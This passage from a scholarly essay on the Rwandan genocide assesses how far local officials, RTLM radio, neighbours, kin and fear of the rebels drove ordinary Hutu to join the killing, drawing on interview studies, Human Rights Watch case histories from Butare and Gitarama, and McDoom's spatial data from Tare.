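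The men Hatzfeld interviewed often said they had to kill or be killed. But one of them admitted that once they had begun to take cattle, land and other property, they no longer needed orders or fines to make them go. Straus asked for the most important reason for taking part, and the answers can't show how reasons changed over the weeks. A man who first went out under threat and later went for the cattle could truthfully give either reason.

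### Excuses, hindsight and missing recruiters

Convicts have good reason to blame someone else. They can present themselves as victims of the state by saying that their councilor forced them to go, or make their crimes sound like self-defence by saying that they were afraid of the rebels. Mironko's prisoners cited the proverb that when elephants fight, the grass gets trampled, and told him, "We are the grass." Face-to-face mobilization might therefore feature so prominently in the convicts' testimony partly because it excuses them.

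However, prisoners could also have used radio as an excuse. By 2002 the Media Trial was under way and RTLM was notorious. One of the killers Hatzfeld interviewed, quoted in Kirkus Reviews, said the evil of the radios was "too well calculated for us to oppose it". Prisoners looking for someone to accuse could have blamed RTLM, but only 15 percent did, which makes the denials more credible.

The survey does not settle whether local authorities or radio did more to mobilize participation, because blaming radio was a less useful excuse than blaming an official. An official could threaten to burn down a man's house, whereas an announcer could mostly only persuade him. A man who said that RTLM had led him to kill had to admit that he had listened to an extremist station and believed it. The prisoners Mironko interviewed were reluctant to admit even listening. The testimony therefore probably overstates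 the influence of local authorities and understates that of radio, though nobody can say by how much.

Even perpetrators who answered honestly would have had difficulty saying whether radio led them to take part, because they had to know what they would have done without it. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2009 draft opens with a perpetrator interviewed by Straus, who said that without what the radio had declared, people "would not have gone into the attacks". The men who said that radio made no difference were also making a claim about what would have happened without it. Someone who had heard for months that the Tutsi was the enemy might have refused his councilor if he had never heard it, but eight years later he would remember the councilor coming to his door.

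The same problem applies to local authorities. In many places recruiters called at every house, including those of men who hid, pretended to be ill or paid to be left alone. Straus interviewed only participants, so his survey can show that most of them were recruited in person, but not how much a visit raised the chance that a man would take part.

The survey is weakest on influence that passed from one person to another. Li heard of an opposition activist called Ngerageze who, according to an acquaintance, learned from RTLM "that you had to forget about parties and think only of ethnicity". He became a local militia leader. The story is second-hand, and Li does not claim to know how much the broadcast mattered. But if it is true, every man Ngerageze recruited could have honestly told Straus that radio had nothing to do with his decision.

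Straus's own results suggest that such cases were not rare, since the men who said radio had incited them were more often leaders. To count the recruits who owed their participation indirectly to RTLM, a researcher would have to ask each prisoner who had recruited him, then find the recruiter and ask what had motivated him. But many of the recruiters were dead or abroad by 2002.

The interviews are still useful. Straus, Mironko and Hatzfeld chose their subjects in different ways, but all heard that local leaders or armed men had brought people into the killing. The testimony is strong evidence of how participants joined, weaker evidence of why they agreed, and little evidence of why the leaders had decided on genocide. As Straus points out, ordinary perpetrators were responding to decisions that others had already made.

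### What Straus concedes to radio

Straus accepts that RTLM had some effect. It provoked attacks around Kigali, and he thinks it probably also spurred on a small number of important local killers and helped elites to coordinate. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), the latest version of his study, he writes that radio "emboldened hard-liners and reinforced face-to-face mobilization".

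Straus suggests that RTLM's influence was political. In the days after 6 April, hardliners and moderates in many communes competed for control while people watched to see who would win. RTLM's belligerent tone signalled that the hardliners had power and that those at the top wanted Hutu to fight the Tutsi. This made it harder for moderates to argue for calm and narrowed the choices that ordinary people believed they had. Straus offers this as a hypothesis that fits his evidence, and he thinks the hardliners' control of the army and militias, together with the war, did more to give them the upper hand.

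Straus calls radio's effects "marginal" and "conditional". "Conditional" is easier to defend, since his evidence suggests that radio worked mainly where officials, militias or soldiers were ready to act on it. But by his own account, whole communities turned to killing once hardliners had won control of them. If RTLM helped decide even a few of those local contests, it could have contributed to a large number of deaths while directly influencing only a handful of people.

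Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest. Both describe a radio station that influenced some leaders and violent men, who then recruited others in person.

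## Butare, Gitarama and Giti: what happened where officials resisted

The convicted killers Straus interviewed could tell him that an official had come to their door, but not what they would have done otherwise. Places where officials refused to join the killing offer some evidence of this. If local authorities influenced participation, few civilians should have taken part while those officials resisted, and many more after the officials gave in or lost their posts.

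*Extending the Genocide*, a chapter of Alison Des Forges's report for Human Rights Watch, finds that relatively few Tutsi died where officials were still resisting in mid-April. These areas included most of Butare and Gitarama prefectures and a few isolated communes elsewhere, such as Giti in the north-east. But when the interim government broke the resistance, it also sent in soldiers and militiamen, so it is hard to isolate the officials' own influence.

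### Butare under a prefect who refused

About 140,000 Tutsi lived in Butare, more than 17 percent of the population and the highest share of any prefecture. The prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana (not to be confused with President Habyarimana), was an engineer with an American doctorate and the only Tutsi prefect in the country.

Soldiers in Butare town began killing Tutsi in small numbers on 7 April. Two days later, people fleeing massacres in Gikongoro, the prefecture to the west, began crossing into Butare, and attackers followed them. Major Cyriaque Habyarabatuma, the local commander of the National Police, sent men to the border. The bourgmestres of Runyinya and Maraba organized Hutu and Tutsi to fight off the attackers together.

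Habyalimana tried to prevent killing through the same administrative hierarchy that other prefects used to organize it. According to Human Rights Watch, he called in the bourgmestres on 10 April, told them they were responsible for order, and later had them hold public meetings to calm people. He forbade patrols and roadblocks that officials had not authorized, and told residents not to let anyone search their homes without a warrant. He stayed away from the interim government's meeting of prefects on 11 April. The next night the long-distance telephone lines went dead, and he could no longer easily check official claims with colleagues in the capital. On 16 April he and the prefect of Gikongoro urged people to listen "with a very critical ear" to every radio station.

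His authority did not reach everywhere. Human Rights Watch's *The Massacres* describes how Ladislas Ntaganzwa, the bourgmestre of Nyakizu, a commune on the Burundian border, defied him and organized massacres. Ntaganzwa belonged to MDR-Power, the Hutu Power wing of the opposition party MDR, and had won office in 1993 after its youth wing beat and intimidated his rivals. In April 1994 he sent fleeing Tutsi to Cyahinda church, promising protection, ordered other residents to keep away from it, and drove around the commune collecting attackers he trusted. The killings began on 13 April, and two days later attackers assaulted the church, where some 20,000 people had gathered.

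Ntaganzwa did not need every official below him. The councilor of Rutobwe sector had a Tutsi wife, and a resident recalled that members of the party's youth wing were called to meetings while the councilor was not. A local party man ran the sector instead.

Large-scale killing in Butare began in Nyakizu, the commune whose bourgmestre wanted it, which suggests that a bourgmestre could matter more than a prefect. But Nyakizu was unusual in other ways. About 15,000 Burundians, mostly Hutu who had fled a largely Tutsi army, had arrived there in late 1993, and young men had been training as militia for months. Another bourgmestre might have had difficulty keeping the peace.

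### The dismissal and the speech of 19 April

On the evening of 17 April, Radio Rwanda announced Habyalimana's dismissal. The news had already reported that he missed the prefects' meeting, an unusual item that made him look negligent. Soldiers or police later executed him, and his family were murdered.

Massacres began in several communes the next day, before a new prefect had taken office. In Kigembe, officials and party leaders launched an attack on 2,000 to 3,000 people at the communal offices. At Kansi, in Nyaruhengeri commune, Hutu and Tutsi had guarded roadblocks together until that day. On 19 April former soldiers and councilors led thousands of men against the church and school there and killed more than 10,000 people.

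That morning the interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, came to Butare town with several ministers to install the new prefect, Sylvain Nsabimana. Most of the prefecture's bourgmestres and councilors were in the audience. Sindikubwabo told them to "act like adults", condemned people who only watched while others worked, and said that whoever was responsible for getting rid of such people should do it fast. He did not explicitly tell the officials to kill Tutsi, but he used "work" to mean killing, as RTLM did. He also warned that he would be watching how each official behaved.

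The bourgmestre of Huye asked what he should say to residents who wanted "to begin conflicts". Justin Mugenzi, the minister of trade, replied that if the population got angry, "it should be allowed to do what it wants". The bourgmestre reportedly decided to make no further attempt to stop the violence. Joseph Kanyabashi, whose commune of Ngoma included Butare town, publicly promised to support the government, and Radio Rwanda later broadcast his promise. But one witness heard him tell a crowd the same afternoon that the slaughter must not happen.

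At the same time, the government was changing the forces stationed in Butare. Around mid-April, some 120 of the prefecture's 300 National Police left for the front, and on the day Habyalimana left office the army ordered Habyarabatuma to follow them. On 20 April about a hundred Presidential Guards and militiamen arrived by bus, according to Human Rights Watch. That day soldiers killed Rosalie Gicanda, the elderly widow of a Tutsi king, which convinced many Tutsi that nobody was safe. Over the next few days soldiers went to the homes of prominent Tutsi and Hutu opponents they had selected in advance, while militiamen with military escorts swept through ordinary neighbourhoods. Within two weeks the killers had murdered more than half of Butare's Tutsi.

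### Maraba and Shyanda

For *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers*, McDoom (2005) studied four cells through interviews, a survey and gacaca records. One was in Maraba, where the bourgmestre and the local councilor at first appealed for calm. By McDoom's account, a visit from Sindikubwabo on 17 April "unleashed" the attack on 3,000 to 5,000 Tutsi who had taken refuge at Simbi parish, and the bourgmestre committed himself to the genocide that evening. Two days later, former soldiers, a local MDR-Power leader and others organized attack groups and roadblocks in the cell. Only 26 of the cell's 84 Tutsi survived. Seven died inside the cell, and most of the other victims died at the parish and its health centre.

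Sindikubwabo's visit to Maraba looks less decisive in Human Rights Watch's account. He said on 19 April that he had been there the day before, which would put the visit on the 18th. The massacre at Simbi began at about nine that morning. Armed men had already surrounded the church on the afternoon of the 17th and planned to attack at seven that evening, an hour before Radio Rwanda announced the prefect's dismissal.

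The bourgmestre, Jean-Marie Vianney Habineza, was there with a pistol that afternoon. Witnesses thought he had changed sides soon after 15 April, when the prefecture sent a delegation to help him keep order. Some believed one of the delegates had taken him aside and persuaded him to give in. If these dates are right, neither the presidential visit nor the dismissal can explain why attackers gathered at Simbi, although either may have encouraged them and helped the killing spread to the surrounding hills.

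The change in Habineza fits what happened next. One witness said that after 15 April nobody would serve beer to the Tutsi at the church, who had until then walked about freely. But the massacre had other causes too. Soldiers directed it and handed out grenades, and many of the attackers came from Gikongoro.

The officials' part is easier to trace in Shyanda, where McDoom studied another cell. The sector councilor organized patrols and roadblocks in which both Hutu and Tutsi took part. Then the bourgmestre went to Butare town to meet the new prefect. Nobody knows what they discussed, but after the bourgmestre returned, two assistant bourgmestres led residents in looting and burning Tutsi homes in nearby sectors on 22 and 23 April. The next morning they came to the centre of the councilor's sector, demanded to know where the Tutsi were, and told the crowd not to eat the cows until the work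 was done.

The assistant bourgmestres had shown that attacks now had official approval. A local butcher, a known extremist who held no office, immediately gathered men to search Tutsi houses. He had them meet at a bar early the next morning, and that day they killed nearly all of the 41 Tutsi who died in the cell.

In the sector McDoom studied in Nkuli, a northern commune, the councilor needed no persuading. He led attacks from 7 April with soldiers, CDR extremists and villagers, and within two days they had killed 88 percent of the cell's Tutsi.

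### Gitarama: resistance without an immediate dismissal

In Gitarama, the prefecture north of Butare, the prefect Fidèle Uwizeye kept his post until late May. The MDR was the strongest party there, and even some of its Hutu Power politicians at first refused to join the killing because they thought the MRND and CDR were using it to seize power. When militiamen from Kigali raided the communes of Runda and Taba, local officials organized Hutu and Tutsi to drive them off.

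The interim government moved its headquarters to Gitarama on 12 April. Hundreds of militiamen, perhaps more than a thousand, followed and forced four bourgmestres to flee their communes for a time. One bourgmestre had arrested men for slaughtering Tutsi cattle. The youth minister, Callixte Nzabonimana, freed the men, then slapped the bourgmestre in public.

On 18 April, Uwizeye and his bourgmestres asked the government to stop handing out weapons and to end RTLM's incitement. Prime Minister Jean Kambanda answered with generalities about national unity. Hutu Power politicians then berated the officials for failing to support the militias, and a minister warned that any officials who were accomplices of the Inkotanyi would face "very serious consequences". Two bourgmestres later testified that nobody had specifically told them to kill Tutsi. But one of the two, from Nyamabuye, said that when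 someone threatens you and calls you an accomplice, "it is the same as saying go on and do that".

In Mugina, the bourgmestre, Callixte Ndagijimana, went on protecting Tutsi after the six National Police assigned to help him were withdrawn. A survivor quoted in The New Times' *Kwibuka26* remembered the people of Mugina as united and said that no one there could have turned on a neighbour. On 20 April militiamen from Kigali murdered Ndagijimana. The next day a judge came to the market with soldiers, who fired into the air and told the crowd to destroy Tutsi houses and kill Tutsi. Residents who had earlier refused began to join in, and the attackers, led by Burundian refugees, killed an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 people.

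Long-standing hatred cannot explain the sudden change in Mugina, because the people were the same before and after the murder. Within a day, they lost a protector and faced armed soldiers, and either event could have changed their behaviour.

In neighbouring Musambira, the bourgmestre Justin Nyandwi gave up his opposition after militiamen attacked his home. The government replaced him anyway with an MRND leader committed to the genocide. The bourgmestre of Nyamabuye continued to help Tutsi, but at night. He could sometimes get them through a roadblock by giving the guards money for beer or claiming to be taking the captives to a higher authority. He said that neither his office nor the communal police were enough against soldiers or armed militiamen.

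### Akayesu's change of course in Taba

Jean-Paul Akayesu, the bourgmestre of Taba, also attended the meeting on 18 April. Until then he had opposed the killing. The prosecutor and many witnesses at the ICTR said he switched immediately afterwards from protecting Tutsi to killing them. The tribunal convicted him of genocide in 1998.

Akayesu maintained that he had lost control of his commune. A militiaman had shot at him and killed the policeman beside him. Silas Kubwimana, a political rival and honorary vice-president of the Interahamwe, had returned to Taba with guns, grenades and uniforms for his followers, while the commune's nine policemen had seven firearms between them. According to Akayesu, RTLM also cited his height and light skin to suggest that he was Tutsi, and warned that he meant to "exterminate the Interahamwe". He claimed that Kubwimana had then effectively run Taba and had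 taken one of Akayesu's vehicles.

The prosecution accepted that Kubwimana had played a role but described Akayesu as his active partner. In Akayesu's version, militiamen in Taba pushed him aside as bourgmestre and did not need him. The prosecution's version gives more weight to his office, and his conviction supports it, but the court did not have to decide how many residents would have stayed at home if he had continued to resist.

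### Giti, the supposed exception

Straus identifies Giti as the one commune under government control where genocidal violence did not occur. Many Rwandans credited its bourgmestre, Édouard Sebushumba, with this, and Human Rights Watch lists him among the officials who faced down crowds and arrested attackers.

The RPF may deserve as much credit as Giti's officials. *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (Shaw, 2007) reports Straus's finding that the rebels' arrival in a neighbouring commune stalled the rapid escalation seen elsewhere. This would explain why Giti's resistance lasted. Most of Butare and Gitarama held out for over a week before the interim government broke their officials' resistance. If the RPF had reached them in mid-April, they too might have avoided the genocide.

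Survivors dispute that Giti avoided the genocide. According to KT Press' *Komini Giti* (2025), Emelite Nyirarukundo, the local coordinator of the survivors' association Ibuka, said in 2013 that many Tutsi had died there, though perhaps not on the same scale as elsewhere. She also said that a billboard declaring that no genocide had occurred there had been taken down. Some survivors accuse Sebushumba of enabling killings or ignoring them, and several say that abductors used his official car. The article cites no court finding against him and gives no number of victims.

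These accusations do not establish what Sebushumba did. But survivors complain that murdered relatives still lack a decent burial, which is good reason to stop describing Giti as a commune without killings. Even if the violence there was limited, Giti was a single commune near advancing rebels, so its case cannot show that a determined bourgmestre could have prevented genocide elsewhere.

### What officials supplied

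Officials who joined the genocide did more than give orders. These examples from Human Rights Watch all come from Butare.

| What officials supplied | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | In Nyakizu, a patrol handed over a looter, and the bourgmestre freed him the next day |
| Orders | A witness heard Ntaganzwa tell killers at the border, "Get to work. Leave no one alive" |
| Meetings | Nyakizu's school inspector held one in a market, apparently to rally people for patrols |
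| Lists and local knowledge | In Butare town, a cell leader reportedly guided soldiers to Tutsi homes |
| Patrols and roadblocks | Nyakizu's councilors and cell heads had organized nightly patrols since February 1994 |
| Transport and fuel | A driver reportedly used one of Maraba's communal pickups to supply men who were burning houses |
| Rewards | Habineza gave rice to people who buried the dead and held meetings to divide victims' fields |
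| Threats | Sindikubwabo told officials to get rid of colleagues who would not "work" |
| False promises of safety | Ntaganzwa told people fleeing Gikongoro that they would be safe in his commune |

Soldiers and militiamen could also make threats, and they had better weapons than any bourgmestre. But they were less able to replace an official's knowledge of who lived where, or his power to summon residents to a meeting or a patrol without it seeming unusual. In two sectors of Butare town, some Tutsi even joined the patrols of 21 April, because they had been defending the area with their Hutu neighbours until the day before. The other members of the patrols killed them.

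The interim government clearly thought local officials were worth paying. In late April, although nearly bankrupt, it agreed to pay salaries to cell heads, who had never received any from the state. It also dismissed several dozen prefects, sub-prefects and bourgmestres in May and June, but these dismissals cannot account for most of the killing because the worst massacres were generally over by the end of April.

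### Ways around a reluctant official

The government could organize killings without a particular official's cooperation. In Mukingi, a commune in Gitarama where the bourgmestre had been taking Tutsi to safety, a retired officer named Aloys Simba organized young men to attack those sheltering in the schools and communal office, and rewarded the attackers with large quantities of beer. Ntaganzwa's party men similarly replaced uncooperative councilors. In May the government also gave its "civilian self-defense" programme a formal chain of command under retired officers, separate from the prefects and bourgmestres. When it finally removed Uwizeye, it gave his post to the officer who ran the programme in Gitarama.

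Residents did not always need a visit from an official before they joined in the killing. In Nyarugunga, a sector of Kigali, residents recalled that the killing began on the night of the president's death and moved so fast that officials never visited most cells to win people over. According to Pambazuka News' *The History of the Genocide in Nyarugunga Sector*, some residents immediately supported the killing and guided soldiers to Tutsi houses. Because soldiers did much of the killing there, Nyarugunga is weak evidence for what happened in rural communes with few troops.

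These cases suggest that an official who resisted could delay mass participation, sometimes for more than a week, but only until someone with more armed force came to remove him, frighten him or work around him. Residents may also have contributed to the delay. Butare and Gitarama had strong opposition parties, and many Hutu in Butare had married Tutsi, so people there may have been as reluctant as their officials. The histories include no commune where the official changed but the armed men did not, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Rogall's study of visiting militias estimates what the armed men added to participation.

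Radio was part of the pressure on these officials. RTLM named Nyandwi as an opponent of the massacres on 14 April, six days before militiamen attacked his home, and told its listeners that "all the enemies" had gone to hide in Mukingi. Some of Gitarama's bourgmestres discouraged people from listening to the station. If its threats helped to end a bourgmestre's resistance, Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison within communes would not measure that effect.

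Radio Rwanda, by contrast, announced Habyalimana's dismissal, so listeners learned that the man forbidding the killing was no longer in charge. But the announcement mattered because the government really had removed him, and within days Presidential Guards were in Butare to enforce the change.

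## Neighbours, kin and fear of the rebels: the village studies

The removal of a prefect or bourgmestre may explain why killing spread through a commune, but not why some men there took part and others did not. According to Science News, McDoom estimates that about 20 percent of Hutu men, or some 200,000, killed or seriously injured someone during the genocide. Many of the other 80 percent lived under the same officials and within range of the same radio stations. To find out what set the participants apart, Lee Ann Fujii and McDoom studied particular communities, the ties between people there, and how the war had changed relations between neighbours.

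### Fujii's "joiners"

For her book *Killing Neighbors* (2009), Fujii interviewed 82 people. She worked in prisons and two rural communities, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's notice of the book. She concentrated on "joiners", residents who took part in the killing but had not planned it. TFF's *Explanations of the popular participation in the Rwandan genocide* (2014) presents her research as a response to Straus's call to distinguish perpetrators by how much they took part.

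Fujii argues that ethnic hatred and fear do not adequately explain why people joined. In her account, summarized in Perpetrator Studies Network's *Killing Neighbors* (2017), local ties and group dynamics mattered more. A man might go because his brother was going, or because a local leader he knew had asked him. Fujii traced the group's influence to everyday contact ("talking, gossiping, greetings, visiting, sharing beers") and to working together at umuganda. Killing in large groups then gave participants a new identity, which they built by destroying their earlier bonds.

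She also found that the same person might kill in a group and help a Tutsi when alone. This is hard to explain by hatred learned from broadcasts, which would have lasted after the others left. It is easier to reconcile with the view that local authorities forced people to take part, because a man who feared punishment would also behave differently when nobody was watching. His conduct therefore does not show whether he was following his friends or avoiding a councilor's threats.

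Some joiners did mention radio and officials. Scoop's *Rwanda: How Does Brother Kill Brother?* (2005) reports a talk in which Fujii described several joiners. "Eduard" said that broadcasts against the Tutsi and speeches by authority figures had compelled him to take part, and Fujii thought he had really believed them. "Stephan", by contrast, had no interest in politics and "just ended up being there".

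Social ties could also have worked against the killing, since many Hutu had Tutsi friends, neighbours and relatives by marriage. These ties drew people into attacks where someone had already formed a group and was looking for more men. Fujii's account is therefore better at explaining how recruitment spread than who began it.

### A map of the killers in Tare

In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, McDoom (2013) mapped one sector to test how much neighbours and family mattered. Tare, in Maraba commune, had 3,426 residents, 215 of them Tutsi, in 647 households. The killing began there on 19 April, the day after the interim president visited the commune, and lasted four days. Attackers killed 136 of the Tutsi. All but ten died outside the sector, many of them at the parish church where they had taken refuge, so taking part usually meant travelling with a group.

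Before the gacaca trials, each *nyumbakumi* listed everyone who lived in his block of households in April 1994. Two research assistants went to Tare in 2009 and recorded the position of every home on those lists, checking with residents where people had lived during the genocide. McDoom counted people accused of Category 2 crimes as participants, which excluded those who had only looted and the sector's one Category 1 suspect.

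He analysed suspects and convicts separately. To count as a suspect, a person had to appear on both the official list of those tried and a list from confessed prisoners. Of the 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over, 188 were suspects and 91 were convicts.

He then drew circles around each person's home and calculated what share of the other residents inside them were participants.

| Average for each group | Residents without a conviction | Convicts |
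|---|---|---|
| Convicts among people living within 100 metres | 3.3 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Within 200 metres | 3.6 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Within 300 metres | 3.7 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Other participants in the household | 0.06 percent | 0.56 percent |
| Distance to the nearest organizer's home | 220 metres | 170 metres |

The difference between convicts and other residents nearly disappears at 300 metres. Age, sex and other characteristics could account for part of the difference, so McDoom used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of taking part when the others stay the same. Each additional percentage point of convicts within 100 metres raised the odds of being a convict by 4 percent. For a man with a 10.7 percent chance of conviction, the average for Hutu men in Tare, three more points would raise that chance to about 12 percent.

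McDoom's estimates do not show the effect weakening as the circle widens, although he writes that it does. Such a decline would be expected if people influence those they meet most often. For convicts, the odds increase by 4 percent at 100 metres (significant only at the 10 percent level), 20 percent at 200 metres and a statistically insignificant 2 percent at 300 metres. For suspects, the increases are 3, 11 and 10 percent. Participants lived near one another, but the data do not show that the closest neighbours mattered most.

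The household result looks much stronger, but it depends on very few cases. Each additional percentage point of participants in a person's household raised the odds of participation by 21 to 25 percent. The average among some 94 convicts was 0.56 percent, so only about two to five of them can have lived with another convict. Few households contained two men who might have joined, because most men had their own homes once they married.

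The average for residents without a conviction is also too low to fit McDoom's definition. The convicts shared their homes with about 380 people, nearly all of whom had no conviction. These people alone should have brought the average to roughly 2 percent, not 0.06. Either the table or the description must be wrong, at least in the accepted manuscript. McDoom published the data, so others can check, but until they do, the household estimate deserves little weight.

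About 38 percent of convicts were between 25 and 34, and being the head of a household raised the odds of taking part at least sixfold, so the men who took part were not mainly rootless youths. The household finding would fit recruiters going from door to door and expecting each home to send a man. Having more Tutsi neighbours did not make people less likely to participate.

### Pressure from peers and pressure from above

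McDoom also tested whether people who lived closer to an organizer were more likely to join. He defined an organizer as anyone who had planned or led an attack in Tare, and kept only the names that both the gacaca committee and a group of confessed prisoners gave him. Convicts lived about 50 metres closer to the nearest organizer than other residents did. But with all controls included, distance was significant only for suspects, and only in the model that used 100-metre neighbourhoods. He therefore considers the evidence for influence from above "more tentative" than the evidence for pressure from neighbours and family.

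This is a weak test of what officials did. Tare covered less than six square kilometres, and a councilor could call a meeting for the whole sector or send someone to every house, so his influence would not have faded over a few dozen metres. If he had persuaded men equally across Tare, the regression would have shown no effect.

The measures of peers and organizers also overlap. Only one person in Tare was in Category 1, so most of those who led attacks were probably in Category 2 and counted as participants in their neighbours' circles. If such a man recruited the family next door, the results could show his influence as peer pressure. The study is good evidence that participation varied with where men lived, even under the same officials, but it does not show that neighbours influenced them more than officials did.

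Violence began early even in some areas where local officials opposed it, according to *Social networks and close quarters*, an LSE feature on McDoom's later work. This suggested to McDoom that there was popular pressure for violence from below, and gave him another reason to doubt that people simply followed orders. In Butare and Gitarama, however, soldiers and militiamen from elsewhere carried out some of the early attacks, so local residents did not necessarily commit the violence that officials opposed.

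### Other reasons why killers lived near one another

McDoom accepts that his data support only descriptive claims, because he could not vary where people lived. Participants might have lived near one another because they were alike. He doubts that they had moved to be together, since most families inherited their land and sons usually built homes near their parents. But this means that neighbours were often relatives, who might have shared wealth and political loyalties as well as talking to one another.

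McDoom controlled for wealth only indirectly, using the slope and altitude of the land and its distance from the local market, and he had no information on schooling, jobs or party membership. Friedman found suggestive evidence that people who were both educated and unemployed were more likely to take part. If several such men lived along the same path, they could have formed a cluster of participants without influencing one another.

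Shared radio reception could also explain the clustering. People living within 100 metres of each other would usually have had much the same signal. They may also have listened to the same set, and the Tare data do not record who owned a radio. However, a hill would normally block the signal to more than a few houses, so reception should have produced clusters wider than 200 metres. The clustering disappears at 300 metres for convicts but not for suspects, so this evidence is mixed. It is even less informative about men who gathered around one radio in a bar.

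Neighbours could also have had the same recruiter. If he walked along a ridge and collected a man from each house, the map would show a cluster even if those men had never discussed the killing. The regression includes the distance to an organizer's home, but not his route or meeting places.

The trials may have made participation look more clustered than it was. Prisoners who confessed probably knew most about the people who lived near them, and the names they gave helped determine who counted as a suspect. Checking one list against another removes some false accusations, but also participants whom no prisoner named.

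Even if neighbours did influence one another, the map cannot show who influenced whom. When two brothers joined, each one's participation helps to predict the other's. To tell which brother influenced the other, researchers would need to know when each man joined and who had approached him.

### Social networks and the order in which men joined

McDoom (2020) returned to these questions in *The path to genocide in Rwanda*, for which he interviewed more than 300 Rwandans. He found that killers had much larger social networks than people who did not take part. The LSE feature does not present this as proof that networks caused participation, and there are other possible explanations. Men who headed households probably knew more people than younger men did. People who joined attacking groups would also have met others that way, which could have enlarged the networks they described years later.

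In *Omar Shahabudin McDoom. The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*, Herndon (2021) writes that McDoom's book describes extremists who acted first, opportunists who joined them and conformists who came later. If this is right, no single motive explains participation. Radio could have mattered most to the men who started the attacks, while those who joined once a crowd had formed might mainly have been following their neighbours.

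In a presentation on *The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*, McDoom (2021) also lists "ex post radicalization" among the book's claims, meaning that people became more extreme after they had killed. This makes interviews with perpetrators harder to interpret. Straus found that the most violent prisoners were more likely to say that radio had incited them, but some may have come to believe the propaganda only after the violence, when it gave them a justification for what they had done.

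### How the war made neighbours look like enemies

Fujii rejects ethnic fear as an explanation for who killed, while Straus treats fear of the war as one of the main reasons ordinary men agreed to take part. McDoom (2012), in *The psychology of threat in intergroup conflict*, argues that fear turned many Hutu against the Tutsi but does not explain why only some of those Hutu killed. The president's death gave extremists the chance to seize the state, and local circumstances then affected who joined them.

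Interviews from Mutovu, a northern community in the war zone, show how the fear could develop. Jean-Marie, a Hutu shopkeeper, recalled hearing on the radio in October 1990 that the RPF had invaded. He and others reasoned that their Tutsi neighbours were related to the rebels and would have warned them of the attack if they were loyal. Since no warning had come, they concluded that the neighbours were enemies.

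Donatelle, a Hutu farmer there, said that Tutsi liked to stay in groups in the mornings and evenings, and that people claimed they were planning to kill the Hutu. The Tutsi may have gathered because they were frightened too. Constantin, a Tutsi farmer in the same community, remembered Hutu watching everything he and other Tutsi did and accusing them of sending their children to fight for the rebels. Each group's precautions could alarm the other. Donatelle said that fear became widespread after the president's death, and that a councilor led the first killings the same day.

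McDoom expected such attitudes to be stronger after 6 April 1994 than before, and stronger in the north than in the south, which was far from the fighting. He compared RTLM transcripts covering 16 days before the genocide and 39 days during it, about 410,000 words in all. In 2003 he surveyed 294 people in the prefectures of Ruhengeri, in the north, and Butare, in the south. Of these, 104 had committed violence.

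| Change in attitude | RTLM after 6 April | What people reported in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the war as ethnic | More use of *Inkotanyi* and *Inyenzi*, less of neutral terms such as "rebels" | 48.8 percent described growing ethnic distance after the 1990 invasion, and 66.5 percent after the president's death |
| Recalling past wrongs | More than twice as many references to Tutsi rule and related grievances | 75.4 percent considered *ubuhake*, a form of service under the monarchy, unfair |
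| Treating all Tutsi as the enemy | More statements equating *Inyenzi* with all Tutsi, but also more that distinguished them | 70.5 percent said people had seen all Tutsi as the enemy during the genocide, and another 20.6 percent said all Tutsi and some others |
| Demanding loyalty from Hutu | A steep rise in accusations that Hutu were helping the enemy | Twice as many people in the north as in the south said that Hutu in opposition parties had been called accomplices |

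The survey supports the claim that hostility towards Tutsi extended well beyond the people who killed. It is less convincing about the cause, because McDoom did not measure how frightened respondents had been in 1994. He inferred it from where they lived and which period they were describing. After the president's death, the threat from the RPF grew, but extremists also took over the government and the killing began within hours. McDoom acknowledges that this violence could itself have divided neighbours. He also notes that hostility to Tutsi in the north may have predated the war.

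The broadcasts are also uncertain evidence. McDoom treats *Inkotanyi* as an ethnic term, although the judges in the Media Trial repeatedly refused to read it as meaning all Tutsi where the transcript did not support this. Some of the increase may reflect more talk about the rebels once the war resumed. He suggests that the announcers were reacting emotionally to the threat, but announcers trying to frighten their listeners could have used the same words.

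Fear of the rebels also poorly explains where participation was highest. In an average sector of Butare, 26.5 percent of Hutu men were suspects, compared with 19.5 percent in an average sector nationwide, according to figures in McDoom's study of Tare. Butare was far from the front for most of the war, so participation could be very high where the threat from the RPF had been relatively weak. The comparison does not prove that fear was unimportant, because more Tutsi lived in Butare, which gave attackers more potential victims.

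### Radio, officials and smoke from the next hill

Many northerners were afraid regardless of radio broadcasts, because they had seen the fighting or fled from it. Another reason for fear was that Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi had killed that country's first Hutu president in October 1993. In the south, news of the war came mostly by radio and word of mouth. Véronique, a Hutu woman in the southern community of Tamba who had married a Tutsi, told McDoom that people with radios had been afraid after the 1990 invasion, while those without them "were not concerned".

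Véronique's account supports the idea that radio spread fear, but RTLM did not exist in 1990, so the news probably came from Radio Rwanda. She also said that both Hutu and Tutsi had been afraid and that she had heard nobody speak badly of the Tutsi, so news of a war could frighten people without making them blame their neighbours.

RTLM later gave its listeners someone to blame. In McDoom's survey, 61.3 percent of respondents admitted listening to the station, about three times the share of Rwandans who could receive it according to Yanagizawa-Drott's map. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey covered only two prefectures, one of them in the region of the Mount Muhe transmitter. Still, the high figure gives some support to Danning's argument that reception is a poor measure of who heard the broadcasts.

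Officials could also tell people whom to fear. Straus, whom McDoom quotes, thinks that many Rwandans with little earlier hatred began to see Tutsi as dangerous enemies "only in war and only after the state made that claim". This fits the south better than the north, where people like Jean-Marie had reached that view years earlier. After the president's death, Hutu and Tutsi in most of the southern communities surveyed still patrolled together at night against a danger they did not yet see in each other. 80 percent of the Tutsi respondents confirmed the joint patrols.

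In Mwendo, another southern community, people learned who was in danger as the violence approached. Leopold, the secretary of the local gacaca committee, told McDoom that a few days after the president's death they saw smoke from burning houses in Gikongoro. Hutu and Tutsi were both afraid because nobody knew who was setting the fires. When they learned that the houses belonged to Tutsi, the Tutsi grew more frightened and the Hutu less so. Then, he said, people became greedy and began killing and eating other people's cows.

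## Visiting militias and compulsory meetings: natural experiments on organization

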